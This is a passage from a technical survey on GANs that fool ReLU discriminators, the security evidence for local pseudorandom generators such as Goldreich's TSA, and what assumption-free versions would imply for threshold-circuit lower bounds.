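For a chosen error level ε, the theorem compares the fooling generator with H as follows, where depth, size, Lipschitz constant and precision are those of each output coordinate.

| | Target's own generator H | Fooling generator |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | L′ | L′ plus a constant |
| Size | S′ | S′ + 3m + order r·log(1/ε) |
| Lipschitz constant | Λ′ | order Λ′²·poly(m)/ε |
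| Precision | τ′ | τ′ or order log(Λ′·m·d/ε), whichever is larger |
| Discriminators' advantage | 0 | at most ε·poly(m) |
| W1 distance from the target | 0 | at least a positive constant |

The level ε can't be smaller than the PRG's error or fall faster than exponentially in m. In the example, where H copies its input, the generator has depth 5 and 1,900 hidden units, 1,800 for TSA and 100 for the ramps.

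Gaussian noise increases the generator's Lipschitz constant. With a seed of signs, the generator's slope doesn't depend on ε, so the slopes can be polynomial while the advantage is negligible. With a Gaussian seed, the ramps have slopes of order 1/ε or more. A negligible ε then makes the Lipschitz constant grow faster than any polynomial, although the generator's size stays polynomial and its depth constant.

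Alternatively, one can set ε to one over a polynomial, which Chen and colleagues regard as the natural choice. They attribute the factor poly(m) in the advantage to the slope of H, but the discriminator's slope matters as well. At this ε, the binary expansion has only order log m digits, so a zigzag network with polynomial slope can detect those digits. One therefore has to fix a polynomial bound on the discriminators' Lipschitz constant before choosing ε. Their depth and size need no bound fixed in advance, because the PRG works for every polynomial bound on them.

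With either choice, the generator fails even though networks can represent a good one. H produces the target exactly, and there may be a nearly perfect generator with the same Gaussian seed. For example, suppose the target is the uniform distribution on [0,1]^100 and the seed is 122 Gaussian numbers. Applying the Gaussian cumulative distribution function to 100 of them gives exactly the target, and Bailey and Telgarsky show that a small ReLU network can approximate this function closely. The fooling generator uses only the signs of the same 122 numbers, and its output stays at a W1 distance of about ½ or more from the target. As m and the target grow, the discriminators give both generators almost the same average scores.

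The random leaky ReLU targets resemble the generators in Bai et al.'s guarantee, but the fooling generator is not in that family, because its ramps map a wide range of seeds to the same output.

### Limits of the statement

The theorem shows that a specially built generator exists for each target, but Chen and colleagues think ordinary GAN training is quite unlikely to produce it. The theorem is asymptotic, like the one on bit strings. Their experiment with trained discriminators used signs for both the seed and the output, so it did not test the ramps or the binary expansion.

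A constant W1 gap can also be too small to notice. A 64 × 64 colour image with brightnesses between 0 and 1 is a point in a cube with 12,288 dimensions and a diagonal of about 111. Moving that point by ½ changes each number by about 0.0045 on average (in the root-mean-square sense), little more than one step on a scale of 256 brightness levels. A generator could be that far from its target and still produce images that look right. The same argument gives a much larger gap for some targets. If the target is uniform on [0,1]^d and d is at least 2m + 2, using balls of radius √d/6 gives a W1 distance of at least √d/12. This is a twelfth of the diagonal for every such d, or about 21 brightness levels per number, but the general theorem doesn't guarantee a gap this large.

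The fooling generator has constant depth but may have several hidden layers. Chen, Li and Li (2022), in *Learning (Very) Simple Generative Models Is Hard*, obtain a related result for Gaussian noise and a single hidden layer, with only order log d/log log d units per output. Each of their generators is non-Gaussian along one hidden direction and Gaussian in all the others. They prove, without a cryptographic assumption, that no polynomial-time statistical query algorithm, which can access the data only through approximate averages, can tell all these generators from a Gaussian. However, a small discriminator built using a generator's hidden direction detects that generator easily, so none of these generators fools a class of networks as the PRG-based one does. The W1 gap in their proof also shrinks like √(log log d/log d) as d grows. They also point out that the GAN theorem, when read as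 a result about learning, doesn't rule out efficient algorithms that do not output a Lipschitz ReLU discriminator.

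## How far the local pseudorandom generator assumption can be trusted

The constant-depth generators fool polynomial-size discriminators only if local PRGs exist. Nobody can currently prove that they do, because a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. The evidence for them consists of failed attacks and reductions from other problems. The assumption requires only one secure family, with some constant k and some c > 1, so an attack on one predicate, one output length or one way of choosing the subsets does not rule out the others.

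### Attacks that provably fail

A linear test multiplies a chosen group of output signs and checks whether the product is biased. O'Donnell and Witmer proved in 2014 that TSA with random subsets withstands all such tests for output lengths up to m^1.499, as Tan and Vasudevan recount in *Improved Search-to-Decision Reduction for Random Local Functions*. The 2014 result also covers a wide class of semidefinite programming algorithms. The best-known method of this type is sum-of-squares, which looks for a bounded-degree polynomial certificate that a system of constraints has no solution.

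Backtracking search is the natural way to exploit locality. The algorithm reads a few outputs, assigns a value to a seed bit, reads a few more, and goes back when it meets a contradiction. Applebaum explains that this fails because any small group of outputs involves many different seed bits and leaves them largely undetermined, so the early assignments are almost certainly wrong. To recover, the algorithm has to prove that no seed is consistent with those assignments. The record of its search amounts to such a proof in a simple logical system, and with high probability every proof in that system is exponentially long. The theorem covers most predicates with a large enough k, when the output is at most a constant factor longer than the seed. The GAN theorem requires a longer output than that, and the hardness theorem does not cover five-bit predicates such as TSA because their k is too small.

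Chen and colleagues add statistical query algorithms, which see the data only through approximate averages, to the list of methods that provably fail.

These results are weaker evidence than they look, because some of them also hold for a predicate that is easy to break. In *Revisiting the Concrete Security of Goldreich's Pseudorandom Generator*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021) recall that backtracking takes exponential time even when the predicate is the exclusive-or of three bits. Gaussian elimination solves that case quickly, since every output is a linear equation in the seed. Sum-of-squares also fails on such systems. So the lower bounds rule out methods that work locally or through averages, but attacks that use the algebra of the predicate need separate analysis.

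### Attacks that succeed

The two algebraic attacks on TSA described earlier extend to every predicate once the output is long enough. If the predicate is a polynomial of degree a over the bits, the attack that treats products of seed bits as extra unknowns needs about m^a·log m outputs. If the predicate is correlated with the exclusive-or of some b of its inputs, about m^(b/2) outputs are enough for the other attack, or order m if that is larger.

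A designer would like both a and b to be large, but a theorem of Siegenthaler's prevents this: for a nonlinear predicate on k bits, b can be at most k − a. Applebaum deduces that *every* k-bit predicate is invertible in polynomial time from about

m^(½·⌊2k/3⌋)·log m

outputs, where the brackets round down. For k = 5 the exponent is 1.5, and for k = 11 it is 3.5. This is sharper than the threshold of m^(k/2) that papers on the subject often quote.

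Shorter outputs are still vulnerable to slower attacks. Basu, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Random Planted CSPs Below the n^(k/2) Threshold*, give an algorithm with an adjustable parameter ℓ. It runs in time m^O(ℓ) and recovers the seed from about

m·(m/ℓ)^(k/2 − 1)·log m

outputs. For TSA one can replace k by 3, because its correlation with x_1·x_2·x_3 makes each output a noisy equation in three unknowns. At d = m^1.3, ℓ then has to be about m^0.4. The running time is far below 2^m but still grows faster than any polynomial. The same trade-off between time and output length was already known for the related problem of certifying that a random system has no solution, and researchers conjecture that it is optimal there.

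A simpler attack guesses part of the seed. Once the attacker fixes x_4, the term x_4 ∧ x_5 becomes 0 or x_5, so every output with x_4 in its AND becomes a linear equation. Each seed bit appears in 2d/m of the ANDs on average, so guessing about m²/(2d) bits gives m linear equations. The attacker solves one linear system for each combination of guessed values. Yang and colleagues halved the number of guessed bits by choosing each bit based on the values guessed so far, and then added a method for decoding error-correcting codes.

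They tried this on parameters that Couteau and colleagues had proposed in 2018, with seeds of 512 to 4,096 bits. The sets meant to withstand 2^80 operations could be broken in about 2^58 or fewer, and those meant to withstand 2^128 in about 2^78. *Attacks on Goldreich's Pseudorandom Generators by Grouping and Solving* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a practical break that recovered the seed of one instance in 71 hours on 14 processor cores, after about 2^31.3 rounds of Gaussian elimination on 244 variables.

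These attacks matter to anyone using such a generator at a particular size, and Yang and colleagues recommend more complex predicates where high security is required. They also say the attacks don't affect the generators' theoretical significance. With TSA and d = m^1.3, the running time of every attack above is still superpolynomial in m. The limits on output length also matter little, because the assumption needs only some c > 1 and composing the generator with itself provides the remaining stretch.

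### From inverting to distinguishing

Most attacks are designed to recover the seed, but the assumption is about distinguishing the output from random bits, which appears to be easier. A search-to-decision reduction turns any successful distinguisher into an algorithm that finds the seed. Applebaum gave one in 2012 for predicates with an input bit that, when flipped, always flips the output, as x_1 does in TSA. Tan and Vasudevan removed this condition in February 2026.

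The reduction tests whether two seed bits are equal. It picks two positions a and b and replaces each occurrence of either in the subsets with a or b at random. If the seed has the same value at both positions, the output string is still correct for the new subsets. If the values differ, some outputs are now wrong, and the subsets and string together look slightly more random. After roughly m·log m replacements with random pairs of positions, the subsets carry almost no information about the string. The acceptance probability of a distinguisher with advantage ε must therefore change by about ε/(m·log m) in an average step. Repeating the test on fresh blocks of output shows which seed bits equal the first one, which gives the seed.

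Because of the repetitions, a distinguisher for d outputs yields an inverter that needs about d·(m/ε)² outputs, ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = m^1.1 and constant ε, that is m^3.1. TSA is already invertible from m^1.5 outputs, so the reduction gives no evidence that TSA is pseudorandom. The general attack on k-bit predicates needs at most about m^3 outputs when k is 10 or less, so only predicates on 11 or more bits can benefit from this reduction.

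For those predicates, it can be combined with a theorem of Applebaum and Kachlon (2019), who showed how to convert a local PRG of polynomial stretch whose distinguishers have advantage at most 1/m^a, for some constant a > 0, into one whose distinguishers have negligible advantage. The conversion applies another layer of local functions to the output, which increases the constant k. It gets around the problem that random subsets coincide with a small but non-negligible probability. The full assumption then follows if some Goldreich function with a long enough output is hard to invert, a simpler claim that researchers have tested more directly.

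Cryptographers also rely on the assumption elsewhere. Chen and colleagues point out that Jain, Lin and Sahai used local PRGs of polynomial stretch as one ingredient in their 2021 construction of indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. This use gives many people a reason to look for attacks, but it is not evidence that the assumption is true.

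### The choice of subsets

For a long time the main requirement on the subsets was good expansion. *Expander-Based Cryptography Meets Natural Proofs* (Oliveira, Santhanam and Tell, 2022) raised the possibility that the choice of expander matters too, by showing that an expander whose connections are very easy to compute might compromise security in certain settings. The paper's unconditional examples had outputs longer than any polynomial in m.

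Hair and Sahai's *Expanding Codes with Polynomial Stretch* brings the problem into the range that the GAN theorem uses. For every ε between 0 and ½, it gives an efficient way to sample subsets of constant size such that, with high probability, any group of up to m^(1−ε) of them covers at least a fraction 1 − ε of the positions it would cover if none overlapped. Even so, a polynomial-time test distinguishes the XOR-MAJ generator on these subsets from random with advantage close to 1. (XOR-MAJ takes the exclusive-or of half its inputs and combines it with the majority vote of the other half.)

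The construction starts from an error-correcting code. The test fills a matrix with linear combinations of the received bits and computes its rank. The matrix is zero for a codeword, and each corrupted bit raises the rank by at most one. A random string typically gives a much higher rank, so the test recognises codewords even when almost half of their bits are corrupted. Hair and Sahai modify this construction to obtain the result on XOR-MAJ.

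The distinguisher depends on structure built into the subsets and does not work on random ones. The same paper bases a proposal for public-key encryption partly on the conjecture that XOR-MAJ is secure on random subsets. The result also does not cover TSA. But it refutes the idea that good expansion is enough for security, even for a leading predicate. So someone who wants to fix one set of subsets for each m, as the GAN theorem allows, has no simple property to check that would guarantee security.

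### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each an OR of three variables or their negations. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999, held that every algorithm for it takes time at least 2^(cn) on n variables, for some constant c > 0. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that this is false. Lance Fortnow describes the result on the blog Computational Complexity, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For every fixed k, the algorithm decides k-SAT, the version with k variables per clause, and even counts the solutions, in time

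2^O(n·log log n/√log n)

times a polynomial in the numbers of variables and clauses. Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards, and others posted simpler proofs. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a further simplification in late November.

Inverting a k-local function is a k-SAT problem on the seed bits. For each output, one clause rules out each pattern of its k seed bits that would give the wrong value. TSA gives the wrong value on 16 of its 32 patterns, so 200 outputs of a 50-bit seed become 3,200 clauses in 50 variables. The construction needs no extra variables, so the new algorithm inverts every k-local function with polynomially many outputs in time 2^O(m·log log m/√log m). It also distinguishes the function's output from a random string, because a random string almost never has a seed that produces it when d is much larger than m.

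No local PRG or local one-way function can then be exponentially hard to break, though many cryptographers had believed that Goldreich's function was. *Exponentially-Hard gap-CSP and local PRG via Local Hardcore Functions* (Applebaum, 2017) showed that if exponentially hard local one-way functions exist, a stronger form of ETH is true. Since ETH is false, the stronger form is false too.

The GAN theorem does not need exponential security. Applebaum's 2017 paper also notes that a local PRG can have exponential security only if its output is at most a constant factor longer than its seed. The theorem requires polynomial stretch, and at those output lengths, the older attacks on TSA are asymptotically faster than the new algorithm. The table gives the exponent of 2 in each running time, omitting constants throughout and logarithms in the two middle columns.

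| Output length | Guessing seed bits (Yang and colleagues) | Sum-of-squares (Basu and colleagues) | OpenAI's k-SAT algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| proportional to m | m | no gain | m·log log m/√log m |
| m^1.1 | m^0.9 | m^0.8 | m·log log m/√log m |
| m^1.3 | m^0.7 | m^0.4 | m·log log m/√log m |
| slightly above m^1.5 | m^0.5 | polynomial time | m·log log m/√log m |

Security against polynomial-size circuits fails only if an attack runs in polynomial time, and the new algorithm is much slower than that. It does not even give subexponential-time algorithms for every problem in NP. According to Fortnow, that would require a much faster 3-SAT algorithm, one that runs in time 2^(n^o(1)).

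The algorithm has no practical effect either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider (2026) used the paper's own parameters to calculate how large an input must be before the algorithm does anything other than try every assignment. The version that attains the stated running time tries every assignment on all inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. For the version in the main text, the threshold is 2^(10^10) variables. By comparison, the observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. These thresholds apply to OpenAI's algorithm, not to the simpler ones that followed.

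The indirect effect on confidence is harder to assess. ETH had stood for 27 years, largely because nobody had found a faster algorithm, and much of the support for local PRGs is likewise that nobody has found an attack. Hair and Sahai write of a "time of algorithmic surprise" and recommend developing alternatives in case existing proposals are broken. The refutation of one conjecture about worst-case problems is a reason to give less weight to the absence of known attacks, though it doesn't make a polynomial-time attack on random local functions likely.

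### Trained discriminators

Chen and colleagues also tested the TSA generator against actual networks, with m = 50 and d = 200. They trained four ReLU discriminators, with one, two, three and four hidden layers of 200 units, to tell its output from uniform strings of signs. They used the DCGAN training objective and the Adam optimiser with a step size of 0.001 and batches of 128. The measure of success was the test loss

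E[−log D(x)] + E[−log(1 − D(G(z)))] − 2·log 2,

where x is a uniform string. A perfect discriminator would bring this down to about −1.39. One that ignores its input and always outputs ½ scores exactly 0. The test loss stayed above 0 throughout training, so the discriminators did worse than one that had learned nothing. Chen and colleagues concluded that the generator appears hard to distinguish in practice, while acknowledging that they could not guarantee an optimal discriminator.

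A nearly perfect distinguisher exists at this size. Yang and colleagues quote an upper bound of about m²/(2d) + 1 on the expected number of guesses the simple guessing attack needs, which comes to 7 here. The attacker solves 2^7 = 128 linear systems in 50 unknowns, which takes an ordinary computer a fraction of a second, and checks whether any solution reproduces all 200 signs. A uniform string passes this check with probability at most 2^(−150).

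There may even be a tiny ReLU network that does noticeably better than chance. If two outputs share all three seed signs in the product part of TSA, multiplying the outputs cancels those signs and leaves the product of two ANDs. That product averages at least ¼, whereas the product of two random signs averages 0. The network |y_i + y_j| − 1 computes the product of the two outputs with two hidden units. With 200 outputs there are 19,900 pairs and only 19,600 possible triples of seed signs, so a random choice of subsets contains such a pair about 64% of the time. This does not contradict the theorem on linear tests, because the expected number of such pairs is about 3d²/m³, which shrinks to zero as m grows if d = m^s with s < 1.5.

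Training could easily overlook such a pair. Even the best use of it would lower the discriminator's loss by only about 0.016, and training would first have to find it among 19,900 pairs. Gradient-based training is generally poor at finding products of several signs, even when a small network can compute them. Chen and colleagues report no comparison with the insecure generator whose predicate is the product of all five signs, which would have been a useful control because a small network can break it. If the same four discriminators had failed on that generator too, their failure on TSA would reflect the limits of training and be little evidence of the TSA generator's security.

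*Practically Solving LPN in High Noise Regimes Faster Using Neural Networks* (2023) used neural networks on a related problem, learning parity with noise, where the task is to recover a secret from random linear equations, some of them wrong. With 44 secret bits and 20% of the equations wrong, the random initialisation of the weights affected whether a network could distinguish right guesses from wrong ones. In some runs, the test accuracy rose suddenly after the network had overfitted its training data. So even if a network's test loss is flat, the same network might still succeed with longer training or a different initialisation. The method doesn't transfer directly to the GAN setting, where the subsets stay fixed and each sample has a new seed.

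Malhou, Perret and Lauter (2025), in *AI for Code-based Cryptography*, trained a transformer to distinguish Goppa codes, which the Classic McEliece encryption scheme uses, from random codes. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) trained transformers to predict permuted congruential generators, which are common in software but not designed for cryptography. The number of outputs a model needed as input to predict with 90% accuracy grew as the square root of the generator's modulus, and so exponentially in the number of bits of its state. None of these machine-learning attacks is on a Goldreich generator.

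AI systems that devise algorithms probably threaten the assumption more than discriminators trained on samples do. Such a system refuted ETH, and Hair and Sahai credit ChatGPT 6 Astra Ultra with discovering the code behind their attack on XOR-MAJ.

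## Why an assumption-free proof would give new circuit lower bounds

Chen and colleagues show that it would be very hard to prove, without the local PRG assumption, that a specific generator fools even discriminators with constant depth and only slightly more hidden units than inputs. Such a proof would yield a lower bound for threshold circuits of a kind that complexity theorists have sought for decades. Assumption-free proofs do exist for still weaker discriminators, including all networks with one hidden layer and moderate weights.

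### The theorem

Each gate of a threshold circuit outputs +1 or −1, depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a cutoff. TC0 is the class of functions that such circuits compute with constant depth and polynomial size. A circuit lower bound is a proof that some function needs a circuit of at least a certain size. An average-case lower bound is stronger because it shows that no smaller circuit computes the function correctly much more than half the time on inputs from some distribution.

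The theorem concerns generators that turn m independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1 into d numbers. The target is the uniform distribution on [0,1]^d. Fix a depth D, a number of gates S and an error ε that is at least one over a polynomial, and suppose that

- the generator is explicit, meaning that a known polynomial-time procedure computes it, and each output is a ReLU network with polynomial bounds on its depth, size, slope and precision;
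- d is at least c·m·log m for a suitable constant c;
- the generator fools, within ε, every ReLU network with depth of order D, at most 3d plus order S hidden units, and polynomially bounded Lipschitz constant and bit precision.

Then there is a function h in NP on strings of d signs, and an explicit distribution over such strings, for which every threshold circuit of depth D and size S agrees with h on a random string from the distribution with probability at most ½ + ε/2, plus a term that shrinks faster than exponentially in m. Being in NP means that whenever h(x) = 1, there is a short proof of this that can be checked in polynomial time.

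With polynomial slopes and this many output coordinates, the generator's output is always far from the target in W1, even though the theorem doesn't require it. Rounding each seed number to order log m binary digits barely changes the output, so the generator behaves almost like one that can produce only a short list of points. The uniform distribution on the cube is far from any distribution on such a list.

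### A threshold gate is two ReLUs

The proof starts from a threshold circuit that can recognise generated strings and turns it into a ReLU network that can do the same. Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, give the conversion in its simplest form, with bits 0 and 1. If a gate has integer weights and an integer cutoff, the weighted sum minus the cutoff is an integer z, and the gate should output 1 exactly when z ≥ 0. The function

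ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z)

is 1 for z ≥ 0 and 0 for z ≤ −1, and z never falls in between. Since the result is again an exact bit, the next layer can use it in the same way. A circuit with 1,000 gates in three layers becomes a network with 2,000 hidden units in three layers.

The slope of this network depends on the gates' weights. Krishnan and Mossel recall that a threshold gate on k inputs never needs integer weights of more than order k·log k bits, but that some gates need exponentially large weights. Chen and colleagues use ramps of inverse-polynomial width, which suffice if the weights are polynomially bounded integers. With exponential weights, the network would be exponentially steep and fall outside the discriminator class. One can rebuild any threshold circuit from majority gates, which have small weights, but its size may grow polynomially. This growth doesn't matter for TC0 as a whole,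 but it does for a theorem about circuits of barely more than linear size. For circuits that small, the argument covers only those with polynomially bounded weights, unless the generator also fools much steeper discriminators.

### From a continuous generator to a Boolean one

The circuit takes signs as input, whereas the discriminator takes numbers between 0 and 1. The proof therefore applies a steep ramp function to each of the discriminator's inputs, like the ramps that turned Gaussian noise into signs, but centred at ½. Uniform data rarely fall on the sloping part, so the converted data are almost exactly uniform signs.

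The proof turns the generator into a Boolean generator G′ by replacing each real number in the seed with n random bits and rounding each output to a sign. G′ has m·n seed bits and d output bits.

The seed needs enough digits that rounding it barely changes the discriminator's score. Suppose m = 1,000, ε = 0.01, and the generator, the ramps and the discriminator together have a Lipschitz constant of one million. Rounding to n binary digits moves the seed by at most √1000·2^(−n), so 33 digits per coordinate keep the change in score below 0.005. G′ then has 33,000 seed bits and stretches its seed only if d exceeds 33,000. This is why the theorem requires at least order m·log m outputs. Chen and colleagues call the constant c absolute, but steeper networks or a smaller ε require more digits, so c has to grow with the exponents of the polynomial bounds.

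Rounding the output could add a large error if the generator often produced numbers very close to ½, where a tiny change flips the sign. A network with four units per coordinate can detect numbers in a narrow strip around ½. Uniform data rarely fall in this strip, and by hypothesis the generator fools this network, so the generator's outputs rarely fall there either. Rounding therefore adds only an error of order ε.

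If a threshold circuit of depth D and size S could distinguish G′ from uniform strings, the converted circuit with ramps in front would distinguish the original generator from uniform data. So G′ is a PRG for these circuits.

### The hard function

Let h(x) = 1 if some seed makes G′ output x, and −1 otherwise. For the three-bit toy generator in the first section, which outputs two random signs and their product, h(x) is the product of the three signs.

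Draw x from the generator with probability ½ and uniformly with probability ½. A circuit f can agree with h on a generated string only by answering 1. On a uniform string it should almost always answer −1, since at most 2^s of the 2^d strings have a seed, where s is the seed length. Therefore

P[f(x) = h(x)] ≤ ½ + ½·(P[f = 1 on generated strings] − P[f = 1 on uniform strings]) + 2^(s−d−1).

The difference in brackets is f's advantage in distinguishing G′ from uniform strings. This advantage is at most of order ε for every circuit that G′ fools, so none of these circuits computes h much better than random guessing. With s = 33,000 and d = 34,000, the last term is 2^(−1001).

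The function is in NP because a seed serves as the certificate, and a verifier can run G′ on it and compare the result with x. The proof needs an explicit generator for this step.

Chen and colleagues describe this as the easy direction of a well-known link between hardness and randomness. It also holds for conditional proofs. If the local PRG assumption is true, recognising the outputs of a local PRG is hard for all polynomial-size circuits, but that lower bound is only as certain as the assumption.

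### Why the memorising generator is no counterexample

The memorising generator fools small discriminators without any assumption, so for each d, the function that tests whether x is on its list is hard. But the lists are drawn at random rather than produced by a rule, so no known polynomial-time procedure computes this function for all d.

Counting arguments have long shown that hard functions of this kind exist. Mukherjee and Basu (2017), in *Lower bounds over Boolean inputs for deep neural networks with ReLU gates*, recall that a random function on n bits agrees with a fixed one on a fraction ½ + ε of inputs with probability at most exp(−2^(n+1)·ε²). For n = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is about exp(−2.5 × 10^26). There are at most about 2^(10^18) threshold circuits with a million gates, so almost every function on 100 bits is hard on average for all of them, but counting does not give a specific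 example.

The theorem would apply if someone found a polynomial-time rule for producing a polynomially long list that fools the discriminators. The hard function would even be in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, because one could check x against the whole list.

The theorem also applies when the generator is larger than the discriminators. It requires only that the generator be polynomially bounded, so the generator might have d^10 units while the discriminators have d^1.01. Allowing the generator more time only weakens the conclusion. If computing an output takes exponential time, trying every seed still computes h in exponential time, and proving that an exponential-time function lies outside TC0 would also be a major result.

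### What complexity theorists can prove about threshold circuits

The main lower bound for arbitrary constant depth is for parity, the exclusive-or of n bits. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved in 1997 that a threshold circuit of depth D needs at least about n^(1+c^(−D)) wires (connections between gates or from an input to a gate) to compute parity. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online collection of open problems last checked in August 2026, gives c ≈ 2.41 and lists the bound as the best known. The exponent is 1.07 at depth 3 and 1.00015 at depth 10. With a million inputs and constants set to 1, the depth-10 bound is 0.2% more than the number of inputs.

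Parity cannot give a much better bound, because circuits with nearly as few wires compute it. In 2016, Chen, Santhanam and Srinivasan proved the average-case version. For a small constant ε_D that depends on D, circuits of depth D with n^(1+ε_D) wires have correlation at most n^(−ε_D) with parity on uniform inputs.

These results are stated in terms of wires, whereas Chen and colleagues' theorem is stated in terms of gates and hidden units. The difference is large because a fully connected layer from d inputs to d units has d² connections. Parity of n bits needs only n + 1 gates at depth 2. The first n gates test whether the number of ones is at least 1, at least 2 and so on, and the last gate combines their outputs with alternating signs. So a proof that some generator fools all constant-depth networks with slightly more than linearly many *units* would give a lower bound that does not hold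 for parity.

At depth 2 the known bounds are better. According to Krishnan and Mossel, Kane and Williams showed in 2016 that approximating the Andreev function takes n^1.5 gates, up to logarithmic factors. This function takes exclusive-ors of some of its inputs and uses the results to look up an entry in a table formed by the rest. Chen, Tal and Wang's *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (2026) raised the bound to n^(2.5−ε) gates for every ε > 0. That bound is for a function in E^NP, which means it can be computed in exponential time with calls to a solver for NP problems. Nag's *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM ◦ THR and THR ◦ THR* (2026) proved an average-case bound of nearly n³ wires, also for a function in E^NP.

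No one has yet proved that NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP, does not have polynomial-size threshold circuits, even of depth 2. Lijie Chen (2018) calls proving this a major frontier, and in March 2026 Chen, Tal and Wang still counted depth-2 threshold circuits among the frontier questions of the field.

The bounds for ReLU units are weaker. Mukherjee and Basu proved that circuits with one layer of ReLUs and a threshold gate on top need on the order of n^(1−δ) gates to compute the Andreev function, for any δ between 0 and ½, which is slightly less than linear. They also proved exponential bounds at larger depths, but only for circuits whose bottom-layer weight vectors all rank the possible inputs in the same order.

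One reason for the slow progress is the natural proofs barrier of Razborov and Rudich. A typical lower-bound proof identifies a property that the hard function has and that no function with small circuits has. If a noticeable fraction of all functions have this property, and it can be tested efficiently from a function's full table of values, then the test distinguishes random functions from functions with small circuits. But if certain number-theoretic problems are hard, no such test can distinguish random functions from the pseudorandom functions that Naor and Reingold constructed in TC0. Krishnan and Mossel conclude that, under this assumption, a proof that separates TC0 from larger classes cannot have this form.

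### How a slight improvement would separate TC0 from NC1

NC1 is the class of functions that circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth can compute when each gate reads a bounded number of inputs. It contains TC0. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander et al., 2026) cites the widely believed conjecture that the two classes differ, and assumes it to prove that a fixed-depth transformer can't follow a long chain of links without writing down intermediate steps.

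In 2019, Chen and Tell found that a seemingly small improvement on the parity bound would prove the conjecture. It would be enough to show that some NC1-complete problem (one to which every problem in NC1 reduces) needs n^(1+c^(−D)) wires for *every* c > 1, not only for c ≈ 2.41. Multiplying n permutations of five objects is one NC1-complete problem.

A calculation shows why. Suppose TC0 = NC1. Then for some constants k and D₀, a threshold circuit of depth D₀ with n^k wires multiplies n permutations. One can make this cheaper by cutting the list into blocks of length b, multiplying within each block, and repeating the procedure on the shorter list of products. The first round costs (n/b)·b^k = n·b^(k−1) wires. With a budget of n^(1+η) wires per round, b can be n^(η/(k−1)). The next list is shorter, so the same budget pays for longer blocks. After r rounds a single permutation remains, provided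 that

η·(k/(k−1))^r ≥ 1 + η.

The total depth is D = r·D₀, so η is about c^(−D) with c = (k/(k−1))^(1/D₀). For k = 3 and D₀ = 5, c is about 1.08. If the classes are equal, then the problem has circuits with about n^(1+c^(−D)) wires for some c > 1. A lower bound of this form for every c > 1 would contradict that equality.

Chen and colleagues remark that TC0 ≠ NC1 would therefore follow from an explicit generator that provably fools all networks of depth D with about d^(1+exp(−D^0.99)) units. For every c > 1, exp(−D^0.99) exceeds c^(−D) once D is large enough, which for c = 2.41 means a depth of about 370,000.

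But a step is missing from the remark. The calculation works because one can split a long product of permutations into short ones. The hard function from the generator tests whether a string has a seed, and nothing suggests that one can split this problem in the same way. The function is also known only to be in NP. If it isn't in NC1, even a proof that it lies outside TC0 would not separate TC0 from NC1. The theorem does clearly give a new average-case lower bound for a function in NP, which would be a substantial result in itself.

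### Generators that need no assumption

The simplest nonlinear test is a single threshold gate, or halfspace. In 2010, Meka and Zuckerman constructed an explicit PRG and proved, without any unproven assumption, that it fools every halfspace on d signs within δ. Its seed length is of order log d + log²(1/δ) bits.

This generator also fools ReLU networks with one hidden layer, if their weights are moderate. A unit ReLU(w·x + b) exceeds a given positive level exactly when x lies in a certain halfspace, so the threshold argument for bit strings applies to it. If no halfspace has an advantage above δ, the unit's advantage is at most 2‖w‖√d·δ. Averages add up, so a network with incoming weight vectors w_i and outgoing weights a_i has an advantage of at most

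2√d·δ·(the sum of |a_i|·‖w_i‖).

For a million outputs and a weight sum of one million, δ = 5 × 10^(−12) keeps the advantage below 0.01. With constants set to 1, a seed of about 1,400 bits is enough. The covering argument for bit strings shows that the output is at a W1 distance of order √d from uniform. The result extends to uniform numbers between 0 and 1, because converting binary digits to numbers is an affine map, which can be merged into the first layer. So an explicit small-seed generator with a complete proof exists for one hidden layer and polynomial weights.

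This argument fails with a second hidden layer, because the network then applies ReLU to a sum of units and its average no longer splits into the averages of single threshold tests. In 2021, Hatami, Hoza, Tal and Tell constructed a PRG that fools threshold circuits of depth D with at most d^(1+δ) wires, where δ is exponentially small in D. Its seed has order d^(1−δ) bits, and its error is at most 2^(−d^δ). The proof is also assumption-free, and the result matches the strength of the known lower bounds.

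That result carries over to ReLU networks only in a very restricted form, because a ReLU outputs a real number, while a threshold gate outputs one bit. Mukherjee and Basu give the example of a function that reads n signs as the digits of a binary number. Two ReLUs can compute it because it is linear. A weighted sum of threshold gates needs at least n gates, because w gates give at most 2^w different values and the function takes 2^n. They also cite a theorem of Maass that general neural networks can be converted to threshold circuits with a constant-factor increase in depth and a polynomial increase in size. That increase in size is too large here, because the PRG works only against circuits with up to d^(1+δ) wires.

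Some sparse networks do convert into circuits with few enough wires for the PRG. If the weighted sum entering every unit is always an integer between −R and R, then the unit's value is the sum of R threshold gates, which test whether the weighted sum is at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to R. Each connection between two units becomes at most R² wires. If the network has d^(1+δ/2) nonzero weights and R is at most d^(δ/4), the circuit has at most d^(1+δ) wires and the PRG fools it. But if δ is 0.07, like the parity exponent at depth 3, then R can be 2 only when d is above about 10^17. At practical sizes, R would have to be 1, so each unit would output a single bit and be no more powerful than a threshold gate. The class in Chen and colleagues' theorem also includes fully connected networks, which have far too many wires for this PRG.

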